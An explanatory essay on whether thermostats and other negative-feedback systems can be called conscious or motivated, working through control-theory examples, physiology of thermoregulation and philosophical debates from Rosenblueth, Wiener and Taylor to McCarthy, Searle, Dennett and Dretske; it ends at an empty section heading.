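# Consciousness and motivation in thermostats and other simple feedback systems

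## What a thermostat does, and what "conscious" and "motivated" can mean

A thermostat senses a room's temperature, compares it with a set temperature, and adjusts the heating or cooling to reduce the difference. Cruise controls, toilet float valves and steam engine governors work on the same principle, and many of the processes that keep an animal alive do too, in more complicated ways. Philosophers and scientists who study consciousness keep returning to the thermostat because it is so simple. It registers something about its surroundings, and what it registers affects what it does. If a mind needs nothing more than this, then a thermostat has one, so anyone who denies that it does has to say what else a mind needs.

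"Conscious" and "motivated" each have more than one meaning. In some senses a thermostat clearly qualifies, in others it clearly doesn't, and in at least one nobody knows how to settle the question. People who argue about simple systems often shift from one sense to another. This section first explains how a thermostat works, with numbers, and then distinguishes the senses of each word.

### The feedback loop

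Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a university textbook on control, starts with a household furnace and names the parts of the system. A sensor measures the air temperature. The set point is the temperature the occupant has chosen. A controller subtracts the measured temperature from the set point to get the error signal. The actuator, here the gas valve and the furnace, supplies heat according to that signal. Engineers call the house itself the process, and the heat escaping through its walls and roof is the disturbance.

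A thermostat's feedback loop runs through the house. Heat from the furnace warms the air, the air warms the sensor, and the new reading changes what the furnace does. If someone takes the unit off the wall and leaves it in a drawer, it may still react to warmth and cold, but its reactions no longer change anything it senses, so there is no feedback. The box on the wall holds the sensor and makes the comparison, but regulating the temperature also takes the furnace and the house, so the question of whether a thermostat is conscious could be about the box or the whole system.

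Engineers call this feedback negative because the action opposes the gap. Feedback can also widen a gap, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker picks up the amplified sound and sends it back to be amplified again, producing a howl. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter in Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do*, uses a toilet tank to show how unusual the causation in a negative loop is. An open valve lets water in, the water lifts a float, and the float shuts the valve, so opening the valve causes it to close.

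Suppose, then, that a room loses 50 watts (W) of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outdoors. Its heater is of the type that engineers call proportional: it gives 200 W for every degree by which the room falls short of a 20 °C set point. The temperature stops changing when the heat coming in equals the heat going out. With T for the temperature of the room and O for the temperature outdoors, that means

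200 × (20 − T) = 50 × (T − O),

which gives T = 16 + 0.2 × O.

When it is 5 °C outdoors, the room settles at 17 °C. It is then three degrees below the set point, so the heater gives 600 W, and twelve degrees above the outdoor air, so the room loses 600 W. If the outdoor temperature then drops to −5 °C, the loss rises to 1,100 W while the heater still gives 600 W, and the room begins to cool. As it cools, the heater gives more and the room loses less. At 16 °C the heater gives 800 W and the room loses 1,050 W. At 15 °C both are 1,000 W, and the room stops cooling.

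A heater with a fixed output of 600 W also keeps the room at 17 °C when it is 5 °C outdoors, so a visitor with a thermometer could not tell the two heaters apart. When the outdoor temperature drops ten degrees to −5 °C, the room with the fixed heater also drops ten degrees, to 7 °C, while the room with feedback drops only two. Feedback reduces the effect of the disturbance by a factor of five, which is one plus the ratio of the heater's 200 W per degree to the room's 50 W per degree. Pearson's chapter gives a similar calculation for a car. With the throttle fixed for 65 miles per hour on a flat road, the car slows by 5 miles per hour on a 1% uphill grade. In the chapter's feedback version, the effect of the grade is 101 times smaller.

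The room with feedback never reaches its set point. The University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control* explains that a proportional heater runs only while there is a gap, so some gap has to remain to keep the heat flowing. A stronger response narrows the gap. At 2,000 W per degree, the same room would settle at about 19.6 °C in the milder weather and 19.4 °C in the colder. If the response is turned up too far, the temperature starts to overshoot and swing, and eventually the system becomes unstable. The usual way to remove the gap is to add a term that sums the error over time and keeps adjusting the heat until the average error is zero. The room then stays at 20 °C, with the heater supplying 750 W in the milder weather and 1,250 W in the colder. The heater is still running even though the error is zero, which is a reason to be wary of treating the momentary error signal as a sort of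 urge behind everything the system does.

The thermostat in an ordinary house is cruder than any of this. According to the University of Exeter, almost all domestic models use on/off control, which gives full heat when the room is too cold and none when it is too warm. The heater switches on at a slightly lower temperature than it switches off, so that it does not switch on and off rapidly. This kind of control matches the weather only by changing how long the heater stays on or off. To keep the same room at an average of 20 °C, a 2,000 W heater would run for three-eighths of the time at 5 °C outdoors and five-eighths at −5 °C.

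In all these designs, the loop holds the sensor reading steady, and that reading can differ from what the owner cares about. In one of Pearson's examples, a thermostat near a roaring fireplace leaves someone in the study cold. The chapter also recounts a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap. The loop also needs no information about what disturbs it. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, another chapter of Cziko's book, points out that a cruise control needs only the car's speed and cannot detect a hill, a headwind or a trailer. A thermostat likewise has no signal for an open window.

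### Body temperature

Physiologists have long described the body in the same terms. Homeostasis keeps a variable, such as body temperature, within the range a system needs. *A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) lists five parts that a homeostatic mechanism must have: a sensor, some way of establishing the normal range, an error detector, a controller, and effectors that change the variable. For core body temperature, the sensors are in the skin and in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, and the effectors include sweat glands, the blood vessels of the skin and the muscles that shiver. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) reproduces a law that the physiologist Hammel proposed for this system in 1965. Like the output of the 200 W heater, the body's heating or cooling response is proportional to the difference between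 the measured temperature and a set temperature.

The body resembles a household thermostat only loosely. Modell and colleagues stress that control signals in the body are always present and vary by degrees, so the body does not ordinarily work like an on/off switch. Its temperature set point also moves, so a person whose fever is rising will shiver and pull up the blankets at a body temperature that was acceptable the day before.

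A deeper doubt is whether the body has a set point at all. A thermostat has an identifiable component that holds the chosen value. Nobody has found its counterpart in the brain, and Bechtel and Bich describe how some physiologists have given up on the idea of a set point. *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, a physiology teacher's account of unlearning the textbook picture, presents an alternative in which separate loops, each with its own sensing and its own effector, are coordinated only because they all act on the same body temperature. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, treats 37 °C as a balance point that emerges from many such responses. The worked example shows how this could happen. The room with the proportional heater keeps returning to 17 °C after a door has let in the cold, although nobody chose that temperature. An observer who knew only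 the room's behavior might well mistake 17 °C for the set point.

Unlike a thermostat, a person can also regulate temperature voluntarily, by seeking shade or changing clothes. *Thermoregulatory Dysfunction in Parkinson's Disease* describes this voluntary route as complementing automatic responses such as sweating and shivering. A voluntary act has to compete with whatever else the person might be doing.

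The other difference concerns who needs the result. Modell and colleagues note that negative feedback alone does not make a system homeostatic; the muscle stretch reflex uses it without keeping anything in the internal environment constant. Homeostasis keeps a variable within a range the organism can survive in. A room at 7 °C does not harm a thermostat; it is the people in the house who need the heat. Even a bacterium differs from a thermostat in this respect. Glasgow (2018), in *Minimal Selfhood and the Origins of Consciousness*, describes how *Escherichia coli* detects chemicals through receptors in its membrane and changes how it swims to move toward what is good for itself and away from what is bad. He does not think that this alone makes an organism conscious. But "good for itself" has a plain meaning for something that maintains its own body and can die, and it is hard to find one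 for a thermostat.

### Four senses of "conscious"

No definition of consciousness is generally accepted, as *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* acknowledges before adopting working definitions. There is more agreement on which meanings to distinguish. *Consciousness, Motivation, and Emotion* (2000), a chapter on the nervous system, distinguishes wakefulness, awareness of objects and situations, and having phenomenal experiences. A fourth meaning, which concerns the use of information, should be added to these.

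In the medical sense, a creature is conscious if it is awake and responsive, which is what a paramedic checks. This sense describes the whole creature rather than any particular state of it. It is useful but fairly shallow, since someone having a vivid dream is not conscious in this sense, despite experiencing a good deal.

One can also be conscious *of* something, such as a cyclist in the mirror, but it is hard to say what this awareness adds to detection. *A New Motor Approach to Consciousness* (2019) defines a conscious content as any mental representation of which one is aware. That helps sort examples, such as a color, an urge or a memory, but it doesn't explain what "aware" means. People say that a smoke detector senses smoke and that they sense someone behind them. Only the second has to involve feeling anything, so the everyday word "sense" doesn't separate awareness from detection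 either.

Philosophers speak of access consciousness when a system can use information to control what it does and can report it. A person who hears that the train is late can tell a friend, change plans, remember it next week and complain. A basic thermostat uses its temperature reading only for one comparison. Some newer models do more. Pearson mentions thermostats with motion detectors that learn when people are at home, and a model that sends its reading to a phone does something that resembles reporting. Access seems to come in degrees, and a simple device can have a low degree of it.

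The remaining sense of "conscious" is phenomenal consciousness, or experience itself. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* discusses "qualitative character" and "informational access" under separate headings. The distinction matters here because a complete account of what a thermostat does with its reading would still leave open whether it has experience. David Chalmers asks what it is like to be a thermostat, and means the question seriously, in *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*.

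### Four senses of "motivated"

In its weakest sense, "motivated" means goal-directed, or tending toward one outcome despite disturbances. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed defining purposive behavior as behavior controlled by negative feedback. Under that definition, a thermostat's behavior would be purposive.

A drive, such as hunger, is a state produced by an unmet need that pushes toward action to meet it. The University of Basel's course material *The Foundations of Cognition* distinguishes motivation from reflex, with motivation beginning when internal states come to organize behavior. It classes the single-celled *Euglena*'s swimming toward light as an automatic response, triggered by light falling on its eyespot. The thermostat is hard to classify by that standard. Its response depends on something inside the device, since a reading of 18 °C will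 turn the heat on under one setting and leave it off under another, but the thermostat has no need to meet.

Most people understand wanting something as having an attitude toward it, and perhaps feeling its absence. A contributor to *Sentience or silos*, an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the game-playing program AlphaZero "wants" to win in the sense that it pursues that goal, and that the rest depends on what one chooses to call desire. The reply is that a desire someone prompts may differ from one a creature comes up with unprompted. Some writers make experience part of the meaning of motivation. The Center for Future Consciousness' *An Ecological-Evolutionary Theory of Consciousness* (2026), for example, counts motivation among the fundamental features of consciousness. On that usage an unconscious thermostat is unmotivated by definition, which leaves nothing to investigate.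 It is more useful to define motivation as whatever makes a system pursue one available course of action rather than another, and to treat whether anything has to be felt as a separate question.

The most demanding sense is choosing for a reason. The driver in *The Things We Do* can ignore a lower speed limit because traffic has thinned, slow down for snow even though the limit has risen, or do either to annoy a passenger. She sets her own target speed and changes it as her reasons change, whereas a cruise control or thermostat gets its target from a button or dial.

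| Sense | What it asks of a thermostat | What the mechanism offers |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious: awake and responsive | Does it react, and does it have a waking state? | It reacts; nothing in it corresponds to sleep |
| Conscious: aware of something | Is it aware of the temperature? | It registers the temperature, which may or may not be enough |
| Conscious: information available | Can it use the reading for control and report? | One use in a basic model, a few more in a networked one |
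| Conscious: having experience | Is there something it is like to be it? | No agreed test |
| Motivated: tending toward an outcome | Does it counteract disturbances? | Yes, with the heater and the room |
| Motivated: in a drive state | Does an unmet need push it to act? | An error signal, but no need of its own |
| Motivated: wanting | Does it have an attitude toward 20 °C? | A stored value, which few would call an attitude |
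| Motivated: choosing for a reason | Does it weigh alternatives? | No |

Someone who says a thermostat has a goal and someone who says it wants nothing can both be right, because they are using different senses of "motivated".

### The proposal

One way to define "conscious" and "motivated" is by what a system can do. Consciousness would then be responsiveness to situations, and motivation would be choice among options the system has noticed.

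Responsiveness here is the capacity to register differences in a situation and act differently because of them. A noticed option is a possible action that the system has registered, which makes it a candidate for selection. A neuroscience textbook from Macmillan similarly defines consciousness as "the mind's level of responsiveness to impressions made by the senses", but this definition assumes a mind, which is what is in doubt with a thermostat. The same passage cites Francis Crick and Christof Koch for the view that a frog, which snaps at small shapes and jumps at large looming ones, responds a bit like a zombie, so even there responding is not quite enough for consciousness. *A New Motor Approach to Consciousness* includes possible actions among the things a person can be conscious of, which is close to the idea of a noticed option, but it makes no claim about what motivation is.

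How much the first sentence claims depends on which row of the table it is about. If it is about being awake and responsive, it is close to a dictionary definition, and nobody would dispute it. It becomes a substantial claim when "consciousness" means experience, because a system that responds but feels nothing, or one that feels but cannot respond, would count against it. The second sentence would be challenged by a system that is motivated but has noticed only one course of action, or by one that has noticed several and is indifferent to them all. If noticing an option is a way of being responsive to it, the proposal also implies that anything motivated must already be conscious to some extent, though a thing could be conscious without being motivated.

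Taken at face value, the thermostat would be such a thing. It registers differences in temperature and acts differently because of them, so by the first sentence it is conscious, if only slightly. By the second it is not motivated, because a basic thermostat registers only the temperature, and nothing in it represents turning on the heat as one thing it might do, even though "heat on" and "heat off" look like options to an engineer reading the wiring diagram. This is the opposite of how people usually talk. They readily say that the thermostat is trying to get the room to 20 °C, but hardly anyone says that it feels the cold. A defender of the proposal can accept this odd verdict or require more than a switch before anything counts as responding to a *situation*.

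## Whether correcting an error counts as having a goal

A thermostat is motivated in the weakest sense of the word, because the room's temperature tends back toward one value whatever the weather does. People have argued about whether that is enough for having a goal since the 1940s, beginning with an essay by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that could predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior as action that reduces the gap between the current state and an intended one. The essay applied this idea to machines, animals and people, and became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication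 in all three.

### Sorting behavior from the outside

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow examine only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. They define behavior as any change in an object that is detectable from outside. Because this definition covers nearly everything, they then classify behavior, first by the source of its energy.

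Behavior is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which steers using energy that stays in the air around it. A thermostat with its furnace is active, because burning fuel warms the room and the small amount of heat that reaches the sensor only controls the burning. The float valve in a toilet tank is harder to classify. It corrects an error just as a thermostat does, but the incoming water supplies the energy that lifts the float, so the valve seems to be passive by this definition.

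"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behavior purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, and random otherwise. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague and relies on examples to clarify it. A clock's movement is orderly but not purposeful, because it isn't directed toward any final condition. The hands reach noon and carry on, and if someone pushes them ten minutes ahead, the clock stays ten minutes fast. A gun's behavior isn't purposeful either, because the gun works the same way whether or not anyone is aiming it at something. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does behave purposefully, since it turns to follow a ship that turns. People made all three for a purpose, so that can't be what separates them. The torpedo can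 correct its course when it is off target, while the clock has no way to correct its error. A clock that checked itself against a radio time signal and moved its hands accordingly would presumably count as purposeful too.

Rosenblueth and his co-authors next ask whether signals from the goal change the behavior while it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog, or a frog's at a fly, is too fast for anything the animal sees during the strike to alter it. They class such strikes as purposeful behavior without feedback, yet they also write that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback. These two statements don't fully agree. The frog has to see the fly before it strikes, but that is different from correcting an error during the strike. Strictly, the essay equates negative feedback with a narrower class that it calls "teleological" behavior. The frog's strike falls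 outside that class, so an animal can apparently pursue a goal without correcting errors along the way.

The last division is between behavior that predicts and behavior that doesn't. An amoeba follows a source to where it is now, while a cat runs toward where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes higher-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. A basic thermostat predicts nothing, though one that starts the furnace before people come home predicts a little. According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, a bloodhound on a trail isn't predicting either, because a scent carries no information about where the quarry will be next. This is no reason to think the dog is less keen than the cat. Prediction makes a pursuit more effective, but it doesn't show how much the pursuer wants to succeed, or whether it wants anything.

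"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) bases the concept of purpose on the awareness of voluntary activity. When we lift a glass of water to drink, the paper argues, we select the purpose and the muscles follow. An experimenter who stimulates the motor area of someone's brain produces a movement but no purpose. *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (Yin, 2013), a neuroscientist's defense of the idea of purpose, cites independent support for this picture of skilled action from the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein. He argued that ten identical motor impulses sent to a runner's legs would produce ten different, ugly steps. The ground, the load and the position of the limbs keep changing, so a runner needs continual sensory correction to keep an even stride.

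Rosenblueth and his colleagues, however, leave awareness out of their definition of purpose. Their method has an observer look only for a final condition and a correlation, which the observer can do without knowing whether the object feels anything. One of their own examples suggests that the definition also leaves out something important, the motive. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement, reaches for a glass of water and brings it toward his mouth, but his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They compare him to a machine whose feedback overshoots. The comparison may well be right about the movement, but the patient presumably still wants the drink as much as anyone else does, even though his correction has failed.

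### Goals that do not exist

Seven years later, Taylor (1950), a philosopher at Brown University, argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that the essay's definitions were far too broad. Under them, a perfectly still object "behaves" when others move around it, because it changes in relation to its surroundings. The essay does not define "correlation", and in the ordinary sense any two things that stand in some mutual relationship are correlated. A burning candle supplies its own energy and ends up as a puddle in a definite relation to its holder. Anyone who denies that this is the candle's goal has to explain which end states are goals and which are merely where things stop. Taylor doubted that anyone could do this for an inanimate object without implicitly bringing in human purposes.

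He also pointed out that people pursue things that do not exist. Someone may spend years digging for treasure that nobody buried. The search is as purposeful as any successful one, but no signal can come from the treasure, and the 1943 essay had held that signals from the goal are necessary.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They still held that one can recognize a purpose from behavior, and that the method is the same for machines and people. *The Things We Do* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They ask what difference it makes to the analysis whether a human being or a set of mechanical controls is driving. If the car swerves after the man every time he dodges, an observer has good grounds in either case for saying what the car is doing.

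This partly answers the problem of the candle. Moving the man changes the car's path, but moving the candlestick doesn't change how the candle burns. An observer can find a goal by interfering with it. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) makes the same point with a rat that has learned to run through a maze to a food box. If an experimenter floods the maze, the rat will swim to the box. It must have learned more than a series of leg movements, because those would be no use in water. A thermostat gives an observer less evidence of a goal, because its only response to a cold room is to turn on the heat.

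Taylor raised the example of a compass needle, which swings back to north when someone pushes it aside. Rosenblueth and Wiener classed its behavior as passive, but conceded that it seemed desirable to regard it as purposeful, with the resting position as the goal. Von Glasersfeld thinks the example misleading, because the magnetic field alone determines where the needle points, as the wind does for a weather vane. The needle does return to the same place after every disturbance, but a thermostat also draws on a separate supply of energy and compares its reading with a value that can change while the surroundings stay the same. If the needle has a goal, so does a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, and "goal" then means little more than a stable resting place.

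The comparison with a stored value also answers part of the objection about missing treasure, because a present setting can guide present action even if the world never matches it. The phrase "signals from the goal" fits a torpedo, which can pick up the noise of a ship, but it describes a thermostat poorly. Suppose that the room described earlier, which loses 50 W per degree, has a heater with a maximum output of 2,000 W. The heater can keep the room at most 40 degrees warmer than the air outside, so when it is −25 °C outdoors, the room gets no warmer than 15 °C. With a set point of 20 °C, the heater runs continuously, although there is no air at 20 °C in the house to send a signal. The sensor responds to the room's actual temperature, and the 20 °C is a setting inside the device. That is why von Glasersfeld says that the goal of a feedback mechanism lies neither outside it nor in the future.

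The treasure hunter still differs from the thermostat because she is looking for a particular thing she has never seen, in a place where she wrongly believes it is. The thermostat can only be set to a value of the one quantity it senses.

In a rejoinder, Taylor proposed that behavior is purposeful when it comes from an agent's desire for something together with the agent's belief that the behavior will help bring it about. He used both words broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also remarked that an agent does not have to watch his own behavior to find out what his purpose is. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that makes the observer the final judge of purpose. But his remark doesn't show that thermostats lack purposes unless they also lack beliefs and desires.

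### Whose goal it is

In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), Hans Jonas, a philosopher who wrote on the nature of living things, distinguished serving a purpose from having one. For him, showing that a thermostat regulates a room's temperature did not settle whose goal that was. A torpedo serves the purposes of the navy that fires it, and a thermostat serves those of people who want to be warm. Jonas argued that sensing and movement do not add up to purpose, even when one guides the other, unless the outcome matters to the thing that moves. It matters to an animal because animals have needs. A machine still exists when it is switched off for a year, but an organism exists only as long as it keeps taking in material and energy and renewing itself, so it always has something at stake in what it does.

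One possible reply is that the purpose is in the machine. Gordon Pask, a cyberneticist whom von Glasersfeld quotes, held that any system with a purpose *for* it also has a purpose *in* it. Von Glasersfeld illustrates this with a cigarette lighter, which compares and corrects nothing. If a lighter can have a purpose in it, then having a purpose in this sense has little to do with feedback, and Jonas could accept Pask's claim without changing his position.

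William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, explained the difference between machines and organisms in engineering terms. His theory is that organisms act to control what they perceive. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he attributes much of the confusion about purpose to a diagram of a feedback system in Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics*. The diagram had an arrow labeled "input" coming in from the left, which psychologists took to be a stimulus. It was actually the reference signal, Powers's name for the set point as it enters the comparison. Engineers draw this signal as coming from outside because people set the machines they use. In an organism, according to Powers, it comes from internal processes, and nobody can adjust it directly. He writes, "Another name for a natural reference signal is purpose."

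He shows what this changes with a common type of experiment, in which a volunteer moves a control to keep a spot on a screen lined up with a mark. The experimenter treats the distance between spot and mark as the error, but to the volunteer it is just something on the screen. She could decide to hold the spot a little to one side, as a navigator might steer a few degrees off the compass reading to allow for magnetic north. The experimenter would then see a persistent error, even though the spot was where she wanted it. To change her target, the experimenter would have to stop and persuade her to aim at the mark, whereas anyone can change a thermostat's target by turning the dial.

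Powers describes a control system by two relations that hold at the same time. What the system does depends on what it senses, and what it senses depends on what it does together with whatever else is disturbing it. For the room with the 200 W heater, solving the two together for the heat H, in watts, gives

H = 800 − 40 × O,

where O is again the temperature outdoors. The heat tracks the weather, which the thermostat cannot sense, and the temperature of the room, which it can sense, hardly changes.

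Yin compares the steady temperature of a house with its erratic utility bill and concludes that no function could link the thermostat's input to its output. This is true of the heater that sums its error over time, whose output varies with the weather while the room stays at 20 °C. It is not true of the heater just described, which supplies 200 W for each degree below the set point. One can find out what an unfamiliar system of either kind controls by disturbing various things and looking for the one that changes much less than expected. This is a more exact version of what Rosenblueth and Wiener told Taylor. Applied to the thermostat near the fireplace, the test would show that the device controls the temperature of its own sensor. The owner wants a warm study, so her goal and the thermostat's can differ even when nothing is broken.

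Does a set point that comes from inside a system make the goal the system's own? Yin calls internal set points the chief difference between organisms and existing man-made control systems. An experimenter can influence an animal's set points only indirectly, for instance by depriving it of something essential. But a set point can come from inside a system without mattering to it. A thermostat that works out its own schedule from a motion detector generates set points internally, and it makes no difference to the thermostat whether they are good ones. A newborn baby had no part in choosing the set point for its body temperature, but that temperature matters a great deal to the baby. Von Glasersfeld points out that such mechanisms arose through chance mutations that happened to make their bearers fitter. If a thermostat's set point is not its own because it came from outside, it is not obvious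 why the baby's should count as its own. Jonas gives a better reason to count it as the baby's, which is that the baby dies if its temperature goes too far wrong.

Whether a thermostat has a goal also depends on what counts as the system. Yin explains that one control system in a body can act by setting the reference signal of another. A person who feels cold and turns up the thermostat does much the same thing with a device on the wall. When she shivers, the signal that drives her muscles comes from inside her body, but we would still attribute the goal to her rather than to the muscles. On this view, the thermostat is like a part of an organism located outside its body, and asking what the thermostat wants is like asking what a shivering muscle wants. Jonas's question then has a fairly clear answer for the household thermostat. The answer would be less clear for a device that had to keep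 the room warm, without a user, to protect its own circuits. Such a device would have some stake in the temperature, though Jonas would surely have objected that it doesn't need heat to go on existing in the way an animal does, since someone could turn it off and put it on a shelf.

### What a thermostat might believe

Taylor had made purpose depend on belief and desire. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was willing to ascribe both to a thermostat. His *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) distinguishes whether it is *legitimate* to say that a machine believes or wants something from whether it is *useful*. It is legitimate when the statement expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behavior, or repair or improve it.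 McCarthy notes that ascribing mental qualities is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely.

In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, a draft for a popular magazine, McCarthy (1983) gives the thermostat one goal, that the room should be OK, and only three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. The thermostat does not know that it is a thermostat. He found similar language in the instructions for an electric blanket, which warned that a control left on a radiator would "think" the entire room was hot and let the bed get too cold. He says most people could understand this without the word "think", but it probably helped some of them. The warning resembles real talk about belief in one respect, because it explains what the control does by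 what it takes the room to be like, including when it is mistaken about the room.

The test of usefulness gives only weak support for saying that a thermostat has a goal. McCarthy lists several reasons for describing a computer program in terms of beliefs even when one has its complete code. The program's state at a given moment may be impossible to observe, a simulation may be far too slow, and it may be easier to find a fault by first asking which of the program's beliefs are wrong. He says these reasons all come from the limits of our knowledge. Those limits hardly matter for a thermostat, because anyone who can read the thermometer and the dial can work out what it will do.

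The legitimacy test is more interesting, because saying that a thermostat thinks the room is too cold seems to convey much less information than saying the same of Ann. If Ann thinks so, she may shut the window or fetch a sweater, and she can probably say what a room is. None of this follows for the thermostat. McCarthy responds by ascribing mental qualities one at a time, without requiring all of them together. He treats deliberate action in the same way, proposing that an output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. If the set point counts as the intention, a thermostat qualifies, because at 18 °C it turns on the heat with the dial at 20 and would not have done so with the dial at 16. He adds that this sort of "would have" has a definite meaning only within a simplified theory, where one thing can change while everything else stays the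 same, and that a useful concept like deliberate action may seem to vanish if one examines it too closely.

The philosopher John Searle thought McCarthy's remark that thermostats can be said to have beliefs was a good argument against the theory behind it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he quoted the remark and asked readers what it would take for a piece of metal on the wall to have beliefs in the same sense that they and their children do. Beliefs can be true or false, and people can hold them firmly, nervously or superstitiously. Searle thought a thermostat was not even a candidate for having beliefs like these. He argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not, so a theory that erases this difference is no longer about the mind.

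McCarthy compares the thermostat to the number one. We wouldn't bother to invent numbers if every collection we dealt with had only one member, but once we have arithmetic, it would be perverse to leave out the number one. In the same way, a theory of belief should include its simplest case, with a stone corresponding to zero. This is a fair defense of using the word "belief" in a theory, but it doesn't answer Searle's complaint unless the theory also explains what a person's beliefs have that the thermostat's lack, just as we can use arithmetic to state exactly how one differs from a million.

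Daniel Dennett tried to supply that part. McCarthy's draft describes the three stances that Dennett thinks we can take toward a system. We can predict what an alarm clock will do from its physics. We can also predict it from what people designed the clock to do, without knowing whether it has gears or circuits inside. With a more complicated system, it may help to take the intentional stance, which means predicting its behavior from the beliefs and goals it ought to have. Dennett accepts that this leaves no sharp line between thermostats and people, but in *True Believers* (1981) he describes how they differ.

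Dennett suggests setting aside the usual interpretation of a thermostat's states. We then know only that the device registers some quantity as too low or too high and responds. With a different sensor and output, the same controller could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states are about heat only because of its few attachments to the outside world. Dennett then imagines adding more attachments, so that the device can learn the temperature in several ways, see that people are shivering, understand when someone tells it that it is in Winnipeg in December, and order fuel or check the insulation. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the system could do without being rebuilt. Eventually only one reading of its internal states makes practical sense, and Dennett says we can then speak of beliefs about this room and its heat.

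Dennett's test meets Searle's demand for a difference between minds and thermostats, but makes it a matter of degree. The test measures how specific the content of a belief is. This explains why we should hesitate to say that a basic thermostat believes anything about rooms in particular, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a device wants anything. A device might have a thousand sensors and a detailed picture of the house even if nothing that happened there was good or bad for it. The test also concerns how an interpreter can understand a system, so Searle could fairly ask whether the interpretation is of any use to the system itself.

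A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the glass would have broken even if the words she was singing had meant something else, or nothing. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske asks whether a thermostat is any different. In the type he discusses, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch. The bending indicates the temperature and turns on the furnace. It doesn't follow that it turns on the furnace *because* it indicates the temperature, since the strip would start anything connected to the switch.

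Dretske distinguishes what triggers an event from what arranged things so that the trigger would have that effect. In a thermostat, the cooling of the room triggers the heating, but the arrangement was made by people who knew what the bending of the strip means and connected it to the furnace for that reason. The meaning therefore helps explain why the heat comes on, but through the designer's mind. In an animal that learns, Dretske argues, an internal state comes to produce a movement without a designer, because the state indicated the conditions in which that movement was rewarded. What the state means to the animal is then part of the reason it acts as it does.

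Dretske's test is the most demanding of these, and it classifies some cases differently from Jonas's. A bacterium that swims toward food has a need, so by Jonas's standard it has a goal. For Dretske, its inborn response fails for much the same reason as the thermostat's. Natural selection connected the bacterium's internal state to its movement, and what that state indicates in this particular bacterium played no part in making the connection. Shivering would fail too. This result is strange if the question is whether something is at stake for the organism, but reasonable if the question is whether the organism acts on what it believes. People ordinarily use "having a goal" to mean either, which is probably why they still disagree about thermostats when they have the same facts.

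Error correction alone makes a thermostat goal-directed in a sense that an observer can confirm by opening a window and measuring what happens. It also supplies a small part of motivation, in the broad sense of whatever makes a system pursue one available course rather than another. The gap between 18 and 20 °C explains why the heat is on rather than off, if these count as courses available to the thermostat. The feedback loop does not explain why the thermostat pursues 20 °C rather than 15 °C. Whoever turned the dial chose that temperature, and a basic thermostat cannot change it. Animals can also act on a motive without feedback, as a frog does when it strikes, and a cerebellar patient still wants the drink that he spills. Error correction is a very good way of carrying out a goal that something else has set.

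## Whether responding to a situation counts as being conscious

A thermostat that turns on the heat in a cold room is responding, no matter who chose the temperature, and people ordinarily judge whether someone is conscious by whether he responds. A lifeguard who has pulled a swimmer out of the water shouts at him, squeezes his shoulder and watches for any movement. Hospitals score patients' responses with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which Graham Teasdale and Bryan Jennett introduced in 1974. It now gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement, so total scores run from 3 to 15. A patient who obeys an instruction to move gets 6 for movement, one who only pulls away from something painful gets 4, and one who doesn't move gets 1.

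One proposal defines consciousness as responsiveness to situations. An advantage of this definition is that two people can apply it to the same patient and compare results. It also allows for degrees of consciousness, which seems right for someone waking from an anesthetic, and it covers babies and octopuses, which cannot describe their experience. A defender can also argue that all evidence of consciousness depends on responses. Nobody observes another person's experience directly, and researchers learned which brain activity accompanies experience by studying people who could report theirs.

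A thermostat would get the lowest possible score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a 3, and so would a table. The scale measures responses associated with being awake in humans, and a doctor who uses it already knows that the patient is the kind of thing that can be conscious. Applying the idea to thermostats requires the further claim that responding is what consciousness *is*, not just a good sign of it. A sign can be reliable in people without being reliable in other things, as a high temperature is a good sign of infection in a patient but not in a stove.

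### Consciousness as closed-loop feedback

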